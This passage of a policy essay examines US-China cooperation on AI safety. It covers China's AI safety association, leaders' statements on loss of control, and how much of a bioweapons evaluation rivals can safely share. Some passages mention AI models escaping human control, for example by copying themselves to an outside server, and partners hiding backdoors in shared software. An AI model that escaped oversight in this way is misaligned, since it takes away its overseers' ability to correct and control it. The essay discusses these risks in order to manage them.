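CnAISDA lacks most of what a government institute has. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The association apparently does not test models itself, though several of its members do. But two members belong to a ministry, and the association mainly represents China to foreign institutes. This gives foreigners a semi-official partner that Beijing can endorse or disown.

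The founders present CnAISDA differently at home and abroad. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of a launch document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems. The English wording is more demanding because an inspector could check whether a model had crossed a threshold.

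Singer and colleagues believe that CnAISDA's founders genuinely fear catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. In that case, Beijing's support could weaken if foreign institutes refused to deal with CnAISDA. Some foreigners have worked with its members. Singapore, for example, has tested models for weaknesses with BAAI.

### From scientists to the Politburo

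In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, on AI. The official account, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says he also made "suggestions for work". It warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

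Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng said that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI notes that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

Nobody has published Zheng's lecture to the Politburo, so it is unclear whether he gave the same warning there. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that the session marked a change. The official account resembled earlier party statements and did not mention artificial general intelligence, and Zheng's own field is an older kind of machine learning. According to ChinaTalk, the Politburo holds such sessions on subjects that the party's leader considers a priority. Xi was therefore interested in AI before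 Zheng spoke, and Zheng could at most influence Xi's views on it.

Experts may well have supplied some of Xi's language on AI. In 2021 a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai in July 2026, in a speech that also repeated the Politburo's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But "human control" is a common phrase and could have come from elsewhere.

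Yao is unusual in being both blunt and in official favour. Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024. That July, at the same state-backed conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". A year later he and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Politburo member who runs Shanghai.

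Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu, links Chinese industry with foreign scientists. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, but there is less public evidence that China's leaders listen to him. Fu Ying has worked inside the foreign ministry. As early as 2019, she led work on a set of AI principles, including one that AI should be safe and controllable.

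### What Chinese leaders said before and after American pressure

| Date | Who | Statement or event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | National AI plan |
| October 2018 | Politburo | First study session on AI |
| 2021 | Expert committee under the science ministry | AI should always be under human control |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and people need a "stop button" |
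| January 2025 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang | Reckless competition among countries leads to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore |
| April 2025 | Politburo | Warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| January 2026 | Central Party School, ministerial-level session | Balancing AI development with its security risks |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Call for measures to "forestall loss of control" |

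Several of these quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI favours an international halt to frontier AI and chose statements that suggest China would cooperate. Chinese leaders talk at least as much about AI and economic growth.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, after the first Politburo session, Fu's principles and the 2021 ethical norms. The restrictions therefore can't have started official interest in AI or in controlling it. But that interest didn't necessarily come from fear of a catastrophe. China Brief (2025) interprets the 2017 plan as making more general forms of AI a research goal, which is a reason to build the technology.

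For years, officials worried mainly about "content security", which meant stopping AI from producing politically sensitive material. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so a call for AI that is safe and controllable may partly mean AI that the party can control. At a November 2025 Politburo session on online censorship, Xi seemed to see AI more as a help than a threat to party control of the internet, according to CSET.

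Warnings about disaster became more common from 2023, when Chinese scientists were signing statements with foreign colleagues and their government was preparing for the Bletchley summit. The timing suggests that foreign ideas mattered, but persuasion by scientists is different from pressure by a government. The chip controls were still recent in 2023, but none of the statements in the table is known to have been a response to an American demand. Chinese researchers were also publishing more on the subject by then, including tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological attacks.

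### Access and candour

The best argument for talking to well-connected researchers is that some of their ideas have become policy or institutions. Zhang Xinbao's draft helped shape a law within two years. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped turn a foreign idea, the AI safety institute, into a Chinese body with government support. A researcher with no official ties might be franker with foreigners but would struggle to have this kind of influence.

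It is harder to judge whether the well-connected researchers speak freely. Zeng has departed furthest from official policy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, a policy the Chinese government has not adopted. He briefed the UN Security Council that July and stayed on the national governance committee. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

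But in these remarks Zeng, Yao and Zheng warned about AI in general and did not blame a Chinese laboratory or ministry. Beijing has little reason to mind a warning that applies equally to American companies. Telling foreigners about an accident at a Chinese laboratory would be riskier. China's rules against espionage also cover "fabricating or distorting facts", according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, and officials would decide what counts as distortion.

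Fu's position on open-source AI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a researcher's argument reflects belief or convenience. In her article on CnAISDA's launch, she argued that open-source models are safer than closed ones and disputed Bengio's warnings about them. She conceded that criminals may find open models easier to misuse, but said that openness helps people find faults. She may well believe this, but it is also a convenient argument for a former Chinese official when China's leading developers publish their models. A foreign listener can't easily separate the two. Despite the disagreement, Fu and Bengio both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai five months later.

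A survey of what Chinese AI researchers feel able to say to foreigners would help, although people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to answer. Singer and colleagues used their interviews to explain how CnAISDA came about and did not report how freely researchers can talk. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal, such as a Chinese scientist's remark that colleagues might avoid NeurIPS for fear of looking "politically incorrect".

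Chinese researchers who can pass a good idea to their leaders can also pass on a secret, as the weapon scientists could have done in their nightly reports to their superior in 1988. An American who wants a proposal to reach the State Council would therefore do well to raise it with someone like Xue, and to expect a careful answer. Someone who wants to know how a Chinese model failed its tests needs to talk to an engineer from the company that built it. That engineer may need permission to travel, and may not know which facts the government would treat as secret.

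## Which safety knowledge rivals can exchange

When American and Chinese engineers discuss how their models failed safety tests, both sides risk disclosing information they want to keep secret. Engineers from the country that is ahead may give away a method that helps the other side catch up, while those from the country that is behind may reveal how weak its models are or that nobody there tests for a certain danger.

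The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has studied both problems. Its paper *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "proliferation" to mean spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI, and "unintended capabilities disclosure" to mean revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's AI already is. Disclosure can hurt either side. For example, if a country accidentally reveals that the AI running its power grid is easy to fool, a rival learns where to attack.

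People can disclose a capability without mentioning it. If an engineer says that her company has just started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, her listeners may conclude that the newest one can. They could act on that guess even if it is wrong.

Sharing only safety methods doesn't solve the problem, because some of them also improve performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to say something harmful, but also more useful for almost any task. Guest and Williams add that safety research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

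### Four areas of research and their risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of safety research. They considered four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival more than the country that shares.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
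- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
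| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. This doesn't improve the model, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

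The main danger is in building the tools. Engineers who design a check into a chip may need to know a lot about that chip, and a partner could secretly add a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint research of this kind is also easier to accept than the inspections that often prevent arms control, because scientists can test a method before anyone opens a real data centre to inspectors.

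Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Governments do sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese organisations have done so at the UN's telecommunications agency, though they consider this the exception.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. A partner could use the computers to build something harmful, or tamper with the software. Publicly available testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, carries much less risk.

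Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. To find a model's upper limit, evaluators use elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. An elicitation technique can thus help a developer as much as a safety tester. Developers can also use a scored test as a target, and tests for hacking or weapons contain specialist knowledge.

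These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out the benefits. Leaving out the benefits matters most for protocols, because an exchange that only records common knowledge is safe but may not teach either side much. Bucknall and colleagues also say that rivals needn't avoid the two riskier areas.

American and Chinese scientists already publish safety research together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common home of American AI safety researchers' foreign co-authors, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has stayed ahead since. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Joint papers are also weak evidence about what rivals can safely say in private, because researchers publish only what they are willing to show everyone.

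### What both countries already worry about

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between China and the United States in policy documents. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government rules and company papers. They read these in the original languages, picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or form of governance discussed. Two researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their differences by discussion.

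| Agreement | Risks | Ways of managing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, simulated attacks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data or compute, liability, pilot projects |

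The two countries agree most on ordinary product safety. On dangerous capabilities, they often named the same risk but tested for different things. CAICT's 2024 safety test listed hazardous chemicals among more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model would add to what someone could already do with the internet, and whether the same technology would help defenders.

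Some of this is out of date. Government agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Chinese approaches have also changed, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework treats biological weapons as a severe risk rather than as forbidden content.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest a different forum for each subject. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep model weights from criminals. Standards bodies would deal with the reliability of commercial products, and an industry group with labels for AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as rules only for models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

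Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a shorter list just before the Beijing summit. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that both countries may miss one of their few remaining chances to cooperate if they discuss AI only as a rivalry. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes four narrow topics, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises:

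- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety;
- joint or parallel exercises based on invented scenarios;
- discussion of terms and of ways to classify risks;
- channels for communicating about AI incidents.

In the version Tsinghua CISS published, the exercises would focus on system failure and misinterpretation, such as one country mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. The experts who met in Thailand in 2024 rehearsed such a case without revealing anything about real weapons. Terms and incident channels are protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest category. Evaluations are riskier, but Xiao lists them first and the American side also wants to discuss them. It is therefore more useful to ask how much detail about a test the two sides can share.

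### Advice for the organisers

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, another IAPS report, as a guide for people who run unofficial meetings. They drew on the Pugwash conferences, handbooks of unofficial diplomacy, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed safety rules for a new kind of genetic engineering. They admit that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

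They expect two main benefits: participants who understand the dangers should make better decisions at home, and the meetings can help prepare for formal agreements. They also suggest publishing a summary afterwards. If each side knows that the other's experts are worried, it is harder to argue that precautions are pointless because the rival won't take any.

They also describe three ways a dialogue can do harm:

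- Talk of catastrophe makes AI sound powerful, and some listeners go home wanting to build it faster. Guest and colleagues say they have seen people react this way.
- Participants may lose influence because others think they are helping an adversary.
- Someone may pass on knowledge of how to build stronger models.

Much of their advice is about trust. Money should come from neutral sources, because Pugwash lost credibility in the United States by relying on Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. Singapore and Switzerland are good places to meet because they have fairly good relations with both the United States and China. Participants should be free to use what they hear but not to say who said it. They should also know how little influence some of their counterparts have, so that they don't feel betrayed when a counterpart recommends one thing and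 his or her employer does the opposite.

To prevent leaks, Guest and colleagues recommend setting a rule against sharing technical details that could speed up AI development, and inviting people who are likely to follow it. They also suggest keeping military uses of AI mostly off the agenda and leaving out researchers who build the most advanced models, unless those researchers are essential to the meeting.

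That last suggestion has a serious drawback, because the existing dialogues already have too few company engineers. It would be better to invite them and agree beforehand how much detail they may go into.

Some technical subjects need less caution. Guest and Williams name three: keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another, stopping them from seeking power, and detecting when they behave abnormally. Research on these is unlikely to make a single model much more capable. A system trained not to seek power may even be less useful for some tasks. Safety in interactions between AI systems particularly suits a joint effort, because accidents could involve systems from both countries.

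### Exchanging a test for biological weapons

Suppose an American institute and a Chinese laboratory each want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. They could share six kinds of information, ranging from general to specific.

| What they share | What the other side gains | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| That they test for this, and when | A sign that the rival takes the danger seriously | Low, though it may hint at a new capability |
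| The design of the study | A way to get a reliable answer | Low |
| The result that would delay a release | A common idea of "too dangerous" | Low |
| Scores | A check on whether the two tests agree | Low for public models, high for unreleased ones |
| Questions and answers | The test itself | High |
| Elicitation methods | A way to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities | Highest |

The Chinese laboratory and the American institute start with the purpose of their tests and discover that they have been measuring different things. The laboratory counts how often a model gives a forbidden answer, while the institute measures how much better people do with the model than with an internet search alone. A model does badly on the laboratory's test if it recites forbidden facts from a public textbook, although it may add little danger. It could also pass that test by avoiding every forbidden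 fact and still guide a beginner through a difficult task.

Next they discuss the design. The American institute gives two groups of volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills. Of those using only the internet, 20% succeed, compared with 30% of those who also have the model (these numbers are invented). If the model made no difference, two groups of 50 people would still differ by at least 10 percentage points about one time in four by luck. With 500 people in each group, a difference that large would very rarely occur by luck. The Chinese laboratory learns how large a study it needs without learning anything about making a weapon.

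They then agree on a decision rule, such as delaying a model's release if it raises the success rate by more than a set amount. They can do this without revealing how any unreleased model performed.

Two sides can compare results by each running its own secret test on the same five open-weight models and reporting only the ranking. If the tests had nothing in common, the rankings would match by chance once in 120 times. A match would still be weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing, because a generally stronger model tends to do better on almost any test. The two sides could add a pair of models that differ only in whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. If both tests distinguish between these two models, they are probably measuring knowledge of biology.

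So far the exchange has improved both tests and revealed very little. It becomes harmful when the two sides share the questions with their answers. The answers, written by specialists, may together show which problems matter most to someone making a weapon. The questions would also give anyone who wanted a dangerous model a way to measure progress. Sharing elicitation methods is more harmful still. Evaluators may retrain a model to bring out an ability, and the same steps would help someone who wanted to use that ability. An American institute might also need an export licence to send secret test material to a Chinese laboratory.

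Each side has a reason to stop the exchange early. The Americans have more to lose from sharing elicitation methods if their models are more capable. The Chinese may be more reluctant to share scores for unreleased models, which would show how far behind they are or how easily their safeguards fail. Using only public models protects both sides. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers have also built early versions of secure computer systems that keep test questions private. If these become reliable, one side could test the other's model without revealing its questions.

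How much detail rivals can safely share about a test depends on the danger it covers. Guest and Williams would allow more technical detail about tests of whether a model can escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server outside the developer's reach. A government can use a biological weapon against its rival, but it seems unlikely to benefit from AI that its own engineers can't control. But methods for testing whether a model can act by itself may also help developers build more capable agents. An engineer who describes a test that makes sense only for very advanced models also reveals that her company probably has such a model.

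### Parallel work and joint work

Most of this example fits what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for them, such as tests of whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. They wouldn't have to use the same tests or sign a binding agreement. If sharing technical details seemed too risky, they could discuss broader approaches, which in this example would mean study design rather than elicitation methods.

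Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants China and the United States to cooperate more on AI. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises his China Daily article as a call for joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, where testers try to make a model misbehave. In the article, he proposes starting with shared records of incidents and flaws, so that researchers can compare how systems fail and see where they need new tests.

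Sharing records doesn't require access to anyone's models, but joint red-team exercises might. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner with such access could tamper with the model or the testing equipment, though they think the tampering would probably be caught. Parallel testing avoids this danger, but neither side can be sure that the other ran the tests it describes or reported the results honestly.

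Sheehan doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other, but he argues that experts can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. This is plausible, but such conversations only show that the other side knows what to do. A company could employ excellent safety researchers and still release a model before they finished testing it. To prove that companies act on what they know, the two countries would need audits whose results outsiders can confirm, which is one reason to start research on verification now.

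### Whether any exchange helps the follower

A sceptic in Washington could object that any safety knowledge useful enough to share must help China catch up. This is partly true. Guest and Williams accept that sharing many technical safety insights spreads at least a little capability. A trailing company that gets a testing method for free could also save money and put its own researchers to work on a stronger model.

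But that saving arises only if the company would otherwise have developed the method itself. A developer that reports no safety results, like half of the leading Chinese ones, may not be running such tests now, and adopting an American test would take staff time and compute. Chinese developers have shown at least some interest in testing. Tsinghua CISS notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently stressed safety evaluation in public.

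Guest and colleagues also point out that researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, while those who want to keep it secret will probably do so in a dialogue too. A dialogue therefore reveals little that wouldn't get out anyway. The argument is weaker for unpublished work that a researcher might mention over dinner, so limiting how much detail participants share is useful.

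The leader can also benefit from making its rival safer, as the United States did when it explained coded weapon locks to the Soviet Union. Sheehan says he would probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Suppose the two countries shared ten such techniques, each cutting the remaining risk by a quarter. If the effects compounded, risk would fall by about 94% and capability would rise by about 22%. A government would welcome this if it feared an accident, but might not if it feared a deliberate attack. Real techniques don't come with such figures, so someone has to judge each one before sharing it.

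One reason for some caution about exchanging safety knowledge is the race model in which safety research backfires by tempting rivals to deploy systems they had held back. This concern applies more to techniques that make a system safe enough to release than to tests that may show it is unsafe.

The leading country can also learn from its rival. Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators have registered and tested AI models for four years without dramatically slowing innovation. He wouldn't copy their limits on speech, but he thinks American officials could learn from how the system works. Chinese researchers may also find safety methods that Americans have missed, and the United States is more likely to hear about these methods early if its researchers are already talking to their Chinese counterparts.
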